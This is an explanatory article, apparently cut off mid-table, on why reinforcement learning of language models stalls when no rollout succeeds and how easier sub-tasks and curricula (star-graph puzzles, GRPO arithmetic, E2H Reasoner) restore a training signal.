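# Splitting hard reasoning tasks into easier sub-tasks for reinforcement learning of language models

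## Why a model learns nothing from a task it never solves

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, an automatic check or a person scores the attempts, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. AI developers now use it as a standard late stage in building large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it improves their answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It works only if the model already produces a correct answer now and then. If every attempt fails, the update has no correct answers to reinforce, and training can run for days without progress. Many researchers therefore add tasks that are harder than what the model can already do but easier than the target task, the one they want it to solve. The arithmetic of the update largely explains why this can work and why it sometimes doesn't.

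### From predicting text to earning a reward

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and pre-training adjusts the weights so that the network gives a high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pre-trained model predicts text but does not yet answer questions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs that broke, gives the example of a freshly pre-trained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions often come in lists. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on worked examples, which teaches it to answer. The base model is the model just before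 reinforcement learning begins, whether or not it has been fine-tuned this way.

To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A complete answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, the same question yields different rollouts, some of which may be right and others wrong. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The pass rate p is the chance that a single rollout solves the problem, which equals the sum of the probabilities of all correct rollouts.

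In mathematics and programming, a short program can usually score each rollout. It compares the final number with the known answer, or runs the code against a set of tests, and returns a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. The reward is sparse if only a fully correct answer counts and almost no rollout produces one. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress.

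A policy-gradient update then turns rewards into changes of the weights. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model, seen as a rule for choosing the next token.) For every rollout o, calculus supplies the direction in which to move the weights so that the rollout becomes more probable, written ∇log π(o). The training program multiplies each direction by a number A that depends on how well the rollout scored, and adds up the results:

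change in the weights ∝ A₁ ∇log π(o₁) + A₂ ∇log π(o₂) + … + A_G ∇log π(o_G)

A positive A makes the rollout more likely next time and a negative A makes it less likely. The model learns only from its own rollouts and is never given a correct solution, so it can find one only through random sampling.

### What one success in sixteen does, and what none does

The number A is the advantage: how much better or worse a rollout scored than one should have expected. Older methods trained a second network to estimate what to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the second network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. In the form that Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, give, the advantage of rollout i with reward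 r_i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the rollout receives that same A_i.

If one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.242. The correct rollout's advantage is then (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ +3.87, and each of the 15 wrong ones has an advantage of (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ −0.26. With eight right and eight wrong, the advantages would be +1 and −1. GRPO thus reinforces rare successes most strongly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct rollout's advantage equals the square root of the number of failures divided by the number of successes. It also notes a drawback, which is that a rollout that reaches the right answer by luck, with faulty reasoning, is reinforced just as strongly.

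If all 16 fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every difference from it are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so implementations either define the advantage as zero in this case or add a tiny constant to the denominator. Either way, all 16 advantages are zero, and the group contributes nothing to the sum above. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaving out the division does not help, since identical rewards all equal their mean. A group in which all 16 succeed also contributes nothing, but that is much less of a concern.

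When every advantage is zero, only the reward-driven part of the update disappears. Many versions of GRPO also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) stresses that this penalty can still change the weights, but it carries no information about how to solve the problem. In Verma's first serious attempt, for example, the task was beyond the base model, every group failed, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

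### The chance that a group contains anything to learn from

How often a group teaches something follows from the pass rate. Suppose the G rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group is mixed and the advantages are not zero, so

P(mixed group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

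For groups of 16 this gives:

| Pass rate p | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Rollouts per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99997 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | about 110 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | about 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000016 | about 1,000,000 |

When the pass rate p is very small, the chance that a group of G attempts contains a success is about G × p, so it falls in proportion to p. A lone success gets a large advantage, but this is capped (at 3.87 for groups of 16) and can't make up for successes becoming rarer. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that as the pass rate approaches zero, GRPO's correctness signal shrinks at least in proportion to it. Jiang and colleagues derive a matching upper bound in a different way and call the region of very low pass rates a "gradient dead zone".

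At p = 0.01, larger groups or a longer run can solve the problem. Increasing the group size from 16 to 64 rollouts raises the chance of a mixed group from 15% to 47%, and 256 rollouts raise it to 92%. With groups of 16, a run of 1,000 updates on 64 problems each produces about a million rollouts, of which some 10,000 succeed. Each success raises the pass rate slightly, so later groups are mixed more often than earlier ones.

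At p = 0.000001, the same run yields about one success in total. That success produces one small update, which leaves the pass rate tiny and the next success hundreds of thousands of rollouts away. Larger groups do not solve the problem, because an even chance of seeing one correct rollout on a given problem takes roughly 690,000 samples. Generating rollouts is already the slowest part of training, according to Verma, so brute force is impractical. A thousandfold increase in computing would only produce as many successes on such a problem as a problem with p = 0.001 yields today.

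Ordinary training sets contain problems of every difficulty, and much of the computation used on them is wasted. Ellison and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 17,398 mathematics problems, with a group of eight attempts per problem. Under plain GRPO, only 45.8% of the groups were mixed, meaning they contained both correct and incorrect answers. On a set of logic puzzles, only 37.2% were. They then used a short trial run to identify problems whose pass rate had begun to rise from near zero, and favoured those problems in training. In mathematics, this raised the share of mixed groups to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. A common alternative is to resample attempts at a problem until its group is mixed or a cap is reached, but this takes many rollouts when successes are rare. Both methods make better use of rollouts on problems within the model's reach, but neither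 produces a success on problems beyond it.

*DRIFT* (2026) concludes that full-strength GRPO updates should go to problems of medium difficulty, defined as those where at least 80% of groups contain both correct and incorrect rollouts. With groups of 16, that means a pass rate between roughly 10% and 90%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) provides some direct evidence that all-fail groups go with poor results. Across training checkpoints, it finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout fails and the model's relative performance. This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, and weaker than the argument from the formula, because a better model fails on fewer problems whatever the cause of its improvement.

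### Zero successes in 128 samples

Researchers often say that a base model "cannot" solve a task when they have only observed a number of failed samples. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and for a benchmark it is averaged over the problems. Estimating pass@k from exactly k samples is noisy, so Verma recommends drawing a larger number n, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that k samples chosen at random from the n include no correct answer.

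If a task's true pass rate is 1%, 128 samples will all fail 28% of the time. At 0.1%, they will all fail 88% of the time. When all 128 fail, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the pass rate is about 2.3%, so the result can't show whether ordinary GRPO would eventually learn the task or never learn it. Ellison and colleagues allow for this uncertainty in their method. They sample each problem only four times and add half a success to the count, so four failures give an estimated pass rate of 0.1. This lowers the estimated chance that a group of eight fails entirely from 1 to 0.43, and their method loses accuracy without the correction.

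Failing to solve a problem in 1,000 samples is much stronger evidence that a model can't solve it than failing in 8. This difference matters when judging claims that training enabled a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and so for the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones. Learning during training depends on whether a success appears in the rollouts drawn for it. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and found that reward raised the solve rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it.

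### Exploration and credit assignment

The complaint that rewards are "too sparse" often conflates two problems, exploration and credit assignment. The exploration problem is that no rollout succeeds, so there is nothing to reinforce. Credit assignment is a problem even when many rollouts succeed. A rollout may run to thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end does not show which steps led to success or failure, as *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) explains.

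GRPO assigns credit crudely, giving every step in a rollout the same advantage. If the one successful rollout in the group of 16 contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the mistake still receives +3.87. If a failed rollout has nine correct steps and an error in the tenth, the nine correct steps receive −0.26 each. Jiang and colleagues point out the second problem, that a near miss gets the same score as an attempt that went wrong at the start.

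Several methods improve on this by estimating the value of individual steps. They stop a rollout partway, have a model complete it many times, and compare the success rate before a given step with the rate after it. A step that raises the rate earns credit. However, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) points out that if no completion succeeds, both rates are zero, so the dense reward is zero just like the sparse one. Better credit assignment gets more training signal from each success, which is valuable at p = 0.2, but it does not produce the first success when every completion fails. A method that works well on moderately hard problems can therefore fail completely on very hard ones.

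### Why some solutions have almost no probability

The most common explanation for a pass rate of one in a million is a mismatch between the pre-training data and the problems and solutions of the target task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes this mismatch as a distribution gap. Pre-training raises the probability of text that resembles the corpus, and because probabilities must add up to one, unfamiliar text gets little. If the correct solutions to a task use steps that seldom occur in the corpus, the model rarely samples them, so nearly every rollout earns 0 and the reward becomes sparse. A longer horizon, meaning more dependent steps that must all be right, lowers the pass rate further.

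*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy case that illustrates the mechanism, although the paper uses it to make a different point. A source emits 1 with a small probability q and otherwise 0, and a model learns q by counting. With fewer than about 1/q examples, there is a good chance that the training data contain no 1s. The model then sets the probability of a 1 to exactly zero, so sampling from it will never produce one. Real networks generalise from related text and so rarely reach exactly zero, but a lack of examples still pushes the probability towards it.

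Chen and colleagues define the relevant property precisely and call it coverage. It depends on how often an answer drawn from a reference source of good answers has less than 1/N of the probability under the model that it has under the source. The less often this happens, the better the coverage. They prove that drawing about N answers and keeping the best succeeds if and only if coverage is good. The connection is less well understood for GRPO, and they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their results also assume that the pre-training data contain good answers to the task reasonably often, which would not be true if the distribution gap were large.

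*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) cites lower bounds on the number of reward checks needed to train a simplified class of language models. These bounds depend on how likely the base model is to give correct responses. The paper also cites a result in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially under direct training but only polynomially under a staged sequence of tasks. A decent initial pass rate is necessary for learning but does not guarantee it. The paper's own main theorem shows that even when the base model has good coverage, coverage can get worse while the average reward is still rising, and the last stretch towards a near-perfect score can then take exponentially many steps.

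Researchers seldom measure the distribution gaps they discuss, which is a weakness in much of this work. A model's coverage depends on the true distribution of its training data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this distribution in general, and companies often do not publish the data. Parashar and colleagues infer difficulty from human labels or from the model's error rate. But if a low pass rate is the only sign of a gap, using the gap to explain the low pass rate is circular. A task can be hard because its solutions are unfamiliar to the model, long, or both. Telling these causes apart requires models whose pre-training data are known.

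### A software-repair run that was stable and learned nothing

Verma's attempt to train a model on software repair shows how these difficulties accumulate in practice. It used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public code repositories. For each bug, the model issued commands, edited files and ran code in a sealed computing environment. It then received a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 if they didn't.

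The first run collapsed within about 30 steps. The entropy of the model's choices, a measure of how varied they are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma blames rare successes combined with an all-or-nothing reward and the lack of any term in the update to preserve variety. Over the next five versions, Verma changed the training recipe, including by replacing the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one that included credit for features such as output length, the number of commands and the presence of a code change.

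As expected from the arithmetic, the graded reward eliminated groups in which every rollout scored zero. Advantages were no longer all zero, and the last version ran stably up to step 146. Yet the model did not get better at repairing software. The mean reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the best-scoring bugs were the same as before. The new reward gave the updates a direction, but they led the model to run more commands and make more edits without making more repairs.

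A few easy bugs probably supplied most of the passes behind the 5% average, while the rest had pass rates close to zero. If every bug had had a pass rate of 5%, 56% of the groups of 16 would have contained both passes and failures, which is enough to learn from. Verma lists other causes, including the small number of bugs, the difficulty of telling which of about ten rounds of commands had mattered, and the limits of a model of this size. Because no experiment separates these causes, the run does not establish that exploration alone caused the failure. It also does not show that reinforcement learning cannot work for software repair. Verma confines the conclusion to this model, reward and set of tasks, and notes that other teams have done well with denser feedback, larger and more varied task sets, and models specialised in code.

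### What can serve as an easier task

If a model never solves the target task, training has to start on tasks it can sometimes solve. Parashar and colleagues trace this idea to 2009 work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which argued for training neural networks on easy examples before hard ones and called the approach curriculum learning. A curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks to train on at each stage. The easier tasks, or sub-tasks, vary a good deal.

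Some sub-tasks are easier versions of the target task. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a goal. Parashar and colleagues use puzzles with two numbers as a step towards puzzles with six. The rules are the same, but the small puzzle mostly exercises arithmetic, while the large one also requires the model to judge how far it is from the goal and to backtrack. Another way to make a task easier is to shorten the chain of reasoning it requires. The danger of shrinking a puzzle is that the model may solve the small version with a shortcut that doesn't work on the large one.

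Some sub-tasks are parts of a single problem. Jiang and colleagues take a hard mathematics problem with a reference solution and have a language model turn the solution's intermediate results into questions with checkable answers. The last question is the original problem. A rollout that gets only halfway then earns partial reward. This makes exploration and credit assignment easier, but it requires a reference solution.

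A sub-task can also be one of the skills the target task requires, which the model practises alone before combining it with the others. It is still an open question whether combining the skills is the hard part. Finally, partial credit leaves the task unchanged but changes the reward, for instance by giving some reward for each test passed. Verma's run shows how much the outcome then depends on what earns credit. People, a generating program or a language model, including the one being trained, can produce any of these.

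To be useful, any sub-task must meet two conditions. The model must solve it often enough that some groups of attempts contain both successes and failures, and practice on it must raise the pass rate on the target task. A sub-task can meet the second condition without teaching the whole target task. If it raises the target's pass rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model still fails 99 times out of 100, but a group of 16 attempts is about nine thousand times more likely to contain a success, and training can continue with plain GRPO on the target.

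## Path-finding in star graphs: easier examples work where better algorithms fail

Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether a better training algorithm helps when no rollout succeeds. They tried four algorithms on a path-finding puzzle that their base model never solved, and all four failed. When they added smaller puzzles of the same kind to the training data, the model learned to solve the large one using the simplest of the four algorithms. Only some of the smaller puzzles had this effect.

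### The puzzle and the base model

A star graph consists of numbered points, called nodes, on branches that run outward from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of links between nodes, along with the numbers of the centre and the node at the end of one branch. It must write out the path between the two.

One small instance has the links 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199, and the task is to find the path from 97 to 252. Three links contain 97, so there are three ways to start. The branch through 124 ends at 199 and the branch through 285 ends at 182. The branch through 81 ends at 252, so the answer is 97, 81, 252. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches this path and 0 otherwise.

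This instance is a Degree-3-Path-3 graph, meaning it has three branches and each path contains three nodes, counting the centre. The target task, Degree-10-Path-10, has 90 links by the same count, with nine on each path. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced the puzzle in 2024. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, struggle to output the path directly but can find it by writing out intermediate reasoning. The puzzle requires almost no knowledge of the world. A program can generate it at any size, so smaller graphs can serve as easier versions of the target.

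The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights that its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It solved about 20% of the Degree-3-Path-3 graphs and none of the Degree-10-Path-10 graphs. Each run lasted up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 32 and five rollouts per problem. A full run therefore drew at least 32,000 rollouts, and if all of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the pass rate is about one in 10,000. This limit applies to sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier and unusual solutions rarer.

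### Four algorithms, no successes

The simplest algorithm was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If only one of five attempts succeeded, it would receive an advantage of +0.8 and each failure would receive −0.2. With no successes, every advantage was zero.

VinePPO is one of the methods that score individual steps by sampling continuations of a partial answer. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, set the advantage of a step to the change in the continuations' average reward, V:

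A(step) = V(text including the step) − V(text before the step)

If one of three continuations sampled before a step succeeds and all three sampled after it succeed, the step receives 1 − 1/3 ≈ +0.67. On two collections of mathematics problems, VinePPO matched the best accuracy of competing methods in as little as a third of the time. The models in those tests had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions and solved some of the problems. On the large star graphs, no continuation succeeded, so every step received 0 − 0 = 0, and sampling more continuations did not help. In programming tasks such as the Manufactoria puzzles, a checker can give partial credit for each test passed, but the star-graph checker gave none for a partly correct path.

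Progress rewards, which Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2025, also score individual steps, but by how much each step helps a different model, called the prover. The update adds this score, multiplied by five in these runs, to the ordinary advantage. The scores don't separate good steps from bad ones if the prover is so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds. The standard prover is the base model with four attempts instead of one. It never solved the large graphs either, so the scores were all zero.

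Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers. One, which they had trained on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, solved about 65% of the Degree-10-Path-10 graphs and gave non-zero scores to about 50% of steps. The other, trained on both sizes, solved about 85% of the graphs and gave non-zero scores to about 60% of steps. With either prover, the model in training still never solved the target task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training for their scores to help.

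Sampling noise is another possible explanation. If a prover succeeds 80% of the time both before and after a step, the averages of three continuations from each point will still differ 58% of the time by chance. A non-zero score on half the steps is therefore weak evidence that the scores were informative. The smallest possible difference, one success in three, becomes 1.67 when multiplied by five, twice the advantage that Dr. GRPO would give a lone success. The experiment does not separate noise from a mismatch between the models.

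Best-of-N fine-tuning, from Yinlam Chow and colleagues, trains a model so that at least one of N answers is correct, which should encourage varied attempts. If p is the probability that an answer fails, the update uses these weights:

weight on correct answers = N p^(N−1) / (1 − p^N)

weight against wrong answers = N (1 − p^(N−1)) / (1 − p^N)

With N = 8 and p = 0.99, a correct answer has a weight of about 97 and a wrong one about 7, so the method strongly reinforces rare successes. When there are none, GRPO's update is zero. This method's update still makes the model's wrong answers less likely, but doesn't point to a better one. Prakash and Buvanesh capped the weights at 3 and added a penalty for drifting from the base model. With a weak penalty, the answers grew long and repetitive. With a penalty that started strong, training was stable but the success rate stayed at zero.

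Errors in the code could also have caused these failures, since the researchers wrote their own implementations of several methods that had no official one. To check for this, they trained on Degree-3-Path-3 graphs, where the base model already had a 20% success rate. All four methods learned the task, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. On the large graphs, they also gave the two methods with step-level scores about five times as much running time, because each update took about five times as long.

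### Which smaller graphs help

The successful remedy changed only the training data. Dr. GRPO learned the target task when half the training examples were Degree-5-Path-5 graphs. Two other kinds of easier graph did not work:

| Training data, in equal parts | Result on Degree-10-Path-10 |
|---|---|
| Degree-10-Path-10 only | No success |
| Degree-10-Path-10 and Degree-2-Path-5 | No useful improvement; training reward levels off near 0.5 |
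| Degree-10-Path-10 and Degree-5-Path-2 | No useful improvement; training reward levels off near 0.5 |
| Degree-10-Path-10 and Degree-5-Path-5 | Learned; about 85% in the model used as a prover |
| All four sizes | Learned; training reward reaches 1.0 |

A training reward of 0.5 means the model solved the easy half of the data and almost none of the hard half. Prakash and Buvanesh read the model's reasoning to find out why. After training with Degree-2-Path-5 graphs, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which is enough when there are only two. In a Degree-5-Path-2 graph, the destination is directly linked to the centre, so the model only has to find that link in the list. After training on these graphs, it showed no sign of backtracking on larger ones.

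The mixture of all four sizes worked even though half of it came from the two sizes that had failed on their own. The researchers therefore recommend including every available difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which one will help. However, the successful mixture included the Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, which were already known to work. The result shows that the unhelpful sizes did no serious harm, but a broad mixture may still fail if the useful size is missing.

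Better feedback can also produce the first successes. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) used a star-graph task on which their base model earned almost no reward. Their method alternates ordinary reinforcement learning with prompt revision, in which a second language model reads feedback on where a path went wrong and rewrites the instructions. With this method, rewards began to appear around update 50. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone stayed near zero for about 250 updates but then improved too, so the initial pass rate was evidently very low but not zero.

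### Do learned skills shrink the search?

Prakash and Buvanesh explain the transfer in terms of skills. Once a model can reliably follow a branch to its end, return to the centre and try the next branch, it only has to combine these routines to find a correct answer. That leaves far fewer possibilities to search than building the answer token by token.

The best evidence for this comes from the first borrowed prover, which had trained only on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs yet solved about 65% of the Degree-10-Path-10 graphs. What it learned on the small graphs therefore carried over to the large ones. If every large graph had a pass rate of 65%, about 88% of groups of five rollouts would contain both successes and failures, so ordinary training could continue.

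The score is not enough to tell which skill the model learned. A model that tries branches one after another follows about 50 links on average to solve a Degree-10-Path-10 graph, so it would need about 99% accuracy on each lookup to succeed 65% of the time. But a model could also avoid search by starting at the destination and working back to the centre, because each node on the way has only one unvisited neighbour. This takes nine lookups, so about 95% accuracy on each would be enough. The researchers describe forward search with backtracking, but they do not report how often the model used each strategy or how accurate its lookups were.

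The paper's explanation of the Degree-2-Path-5 failure is also incomplete. A model that could reliably follow a ten-node path would find the destination in 20% of the large graphs by exploring only two of the ten branches. The average training reward would be about 0.6 instead of 0.5, and Dr. GRPO would have plenty of successes to reinforce. So the model must also have had trouble following the longer branches, or it stopped searching for some other reason.

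A more direct test would combine Degree-2-Path-5 and Degree-5-Path-2 graphs with the target and leave out Degree-5-Path-5. The first gives practice in following a branch and the second in choosing among several. If the model still failed, that would suggest it needs practice at combining the two skills. The published experiments do not include this mixture, and they cover only one small model and one type of puzzle. The researchers leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

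### Why long examples can give rewards and still teach nothing

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that short examples are necessary in a related path-following task. The input lists the links of two separate chains, each with n nodes, and gives a starting node. The model moves from node to node until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if it started on that chain.

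Before training, the model usually steps forward but sometimes steps back or jumps to another part of the graph. After a long jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose, for simplicity, that it never steps back and has a 10% chance of a long jump at each step. If it starts three steps from the correct end, it arrives without a jump 73% of the time and earns the reward about 86% of the time. If it starts 50 steps away, it avoids a jump only 0.5% of the time and earns the reward almost exactly 50% of the time. Slightly improving its steps would barely change that rate.

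Unlike on the star graphs, where rewards were absent, about half the rollouts here succeed, so a GRPO group would usually contain both successes and failures and have nonzero advantages. But these advantages would reflect luck more than good reasoning.

The two main theorems concern how far the training examples start from the end:

- If a fixed share c of the examples start within a fixed number of steps from the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε from any node. The time required grows at most in proportion to n²/(cε²).
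- If every example starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The proofs assume a network with a single, simplified attention layer, the component that lets a model look up earlier parts of its input. Training changes only the attention weights, and a fixed table specifies which nodes each link connects. The network outputs only nodes and never outputs the same node twice in a row. Before training, it treats all nodes alike, is more likely to step forward than backward, and has a real chance of switching chains. Training uses the exact average update, which removes sampling noise, and takes infinitely small steps. The first theorem also excludes examples of intermediate length, though the researchers believe this condition is unnecessary, and training succeeded without it in their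 experiments.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations whose answers were always 0 or 1. Training only on the hardest problems, which had 14 dependent steps, gave 52.9% accuracy, close to guessing. A mixture of all lengths raised it to 96.2%, and a mixture without the hardest problems still gave 91.6%. To check whether variety alone explained the gain, they compared two mixtures that each had three levels of difficulty and the same share of the hardest problems. The one that included easier levels reached 96.8%, while the one limited to the three hardest levels stayed at 52.9%.

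Very simple examples alone were not enough for the language models. In the small theoretical network, training on starts at most four steps from the end was enough to solve every test example with up to 11 steps, because the same forward step solves every part of a chain and practice near the end therefore teaches the whole task. Mixing Degree-5-Path-2 star graphs with the target gives the combination of very easy and very hard examples that the first theorem allows. However, solving these easy graphs means finding one link in a list, which does not teach a model to explore a branch and return.

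### Training that settles for a poor strategy

The model that explored only two branches had found a strategy that earned half the available reward. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analyse how training can get stuck in this way. Their learner observes some numbers and chooses a single number, which should be close to a target; it is not a language model. The reward combines a penalty for effort, which is smallest when the chosen number is zero, with a bonus that is large only near the target.

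Without the effort penalty, the difficulty depends on the distance d between the learner's average choice and the target, measured in units of the target's effective width. More random exploration makes the target effectively wider. In the simplest case, where the learner adjusts only its average choice, the training time at larger distances grows roughly as

training time ∝ e^(d²/2) / d²

Doubling d from 3 to 6 increases the training time more than 100,000-fold. If the reward instead rises steadily with every move towards the target, the time grows only with the logarithm of the distance, and a curriculum makes little difference.

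The effort penalty adds a second problem. Far from the target, the bonus is negligible, while the penalty always favours less effort. The learner can therefore settle near zero effort, which the researchers call quitting. A good curriculum starts with a target wide enough to prevent this and narrows it once the learner is close enough to keep improving. Narrowing the target too early still leads to quitting, while keeping it too wide makes learning slower than necessary.

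These results assume a linear rule with random variation around its average choice and infinitely small updates averaged over all randomness. Each attempt in the model is a single action, so there are no skills to combine. The model is therefore only loosely comparable to the star-graph experiments, especially since Dr. GRPO had no explicit penalty for effort there. Still, it suggests why adding Degree-5-Path-5 graphs to the mixture could help. Exploring two branches is enough for every Degree-2-Path-5 graph but finds the destination in only 40% of Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, so a longer search starts to earn a higher reward.

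### How an unordered mixture can become a curriculum

The model saw easy and hard examples from the mixture of four star-graph sizes throughout training, with no schedule. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain how a curriculum can emerge from such a mixture during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In their task, the model applies L operations in sequence to a given state and earns a reward only if the final state is correct.

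Once the model favours the correct operation clearly enough, the strength of the training signal from problems of length L is roughly proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where Δ measures how much more likely the model is to take the correct step than an unrelated one. The first factor is tiny when the model is unreliable and the problem is long. The second shrinks as the model masters the task. Strictly, Δ is somewhat lower for longer problems, but using one value for all lengths shows the effect. At Δ = 0.5, the signal is about 0.016 for problems with five steps and 0.000015 for those with 15, so the short problems drive almost all the learning. Once they have raised Δ to 0.9, the signal from 15-step problems is about 0.021, more than a thousand times as strong as before. The short problems have made the longer ones learnable, and no one had to change the mixture.

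This handover is smooth if each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before. If the gap is large, the model has almost mastered the short problems before the long ones give a useful signal. By then 1 − Δ is very small, so training slows and the reward on the long problems stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly. In an experiment with a small network, a mixture of problems with 5, 15 and 45 steps produced steady progress. With only 5 and 35 steps, the reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

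The theory assumes that the model can already perform each operation almost perfectly and only has to learn which one comes next. The model is a one-layer network that initially attends equally to every operation. The number of possible states is very large, and applying the operations in the wrong order almost never gives the right result. The shortest problems must also be learnable from the start. Problems differ only in length, so longer ones require no new skills.

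Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on multiplication with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same base model as in the star-graph experiment. When they trained it only on products of two three-digit or two four-digit numbers, accuracy passed 90% within 100 updates. With five-digit numbers alone, accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. When they mixed every size from three to nine digits, the model learned the sizes roughly in order and made some progress even on the largest. When the mixture had only three, six and nine digits, learning plateaued for long periods and nine-digit accuracy stayed at zero, even though a larger share of the training examples had nine digits.

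An unordered mixture does not always work this well. A uniform mixture failed on the chained mathematics problems in the h1 experiments, and Parashar and colleagues use a deliberate schedule instead. Huang and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover planning or search, and length alone cannot explain the star-graph results. Degree-2-Path-5 and Degree-5-Path-5 graphs differ only in the number of branches, but only the graphs with five branches helped the model solve the target task.

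## Sorting a training set into four levels of difficulty: E2H Reasoner

An unordered mixture of sizes was enough to learn the large star graphs. E2H Reasoner (short for "easy to hard"), a method from Parashar and colleagues, also controls the order. It sorts training problems into four levels of difficulty and gradually shifts the sampling from the easiest level to the hardest. On planning puzzles, number puzzles and school mathematics, a small model trained with the best version of the schedule was more accurate on hard problems than one trained on the hard problems alone. Most of that gain came from the easy problems on some tasks and from the schedule on others, though a badly chosen schedule gave worse results than no schedule.

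### Why easier levels should help

The researchers give two reasons why reinforcement learning fails on hard reasoning tasks. One is the distribution gap between the pre-training data and the target task. They insert intermediate tasks so that training crosses this gap in several small steps. They assume that easier problems lie closer to the pre-training data but do not measure the distance.

The other reason is that rewarding intermediate steps takes more work. A separate reward for each skill that a hard Countdown puzzle requires could guide the model, but someone would have to design these rewards by hand and start again for the next task. Easier puzzles need no new reward, because the program that checks the final answer to a hard puzzle can also check an easy one.

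In a two-number puzzle, the model might have to make 84 from 7 and 12. Only six expressions use each number once: 7 + 12, 7 × 12, 7 − 12, 12 − 7, 7 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 7. A model that picks one of them at random is right one time in six, so a group of eight rollouts will usually contain both successes and failures.

In a six-number puzzle, the solver might have to make 461 from 75, 9, 6, 4, 3 and 2, using every number. A promising start is 75 × 6 = 450, which leaves 11. Adding 9 and 2 reaches 461 but leaves 4 and 3 unused. The solver then has to include them without changing the total, such as with 75 × 6 + 9 + 2 × (4 − 3) = 461.

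If the solver repeatedly replaces two numbers with the result of one operation, there are 6 ways to do this with two numbers, 108 with three, 3,888 with four, 233,280 with five and about 21 million with six. Many of these amount to the same expression, and a goal can have several solutions, so random success is less rare than one would expect from these counts. Still, each added number makes the search many times larger.

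### How a problem gets its level

Three of the five data sets come with a natural measure of difficulty. In Blocksworld, the model must plan the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, and longer plans are harder. MATH contains high-school mathematics problems that people have labelled from level 1 to 5.

| Level | Blocksworld: moves in the plan | Countdown: numbers given | MATH: label |
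|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Easy | 2 | 3 | 2 |
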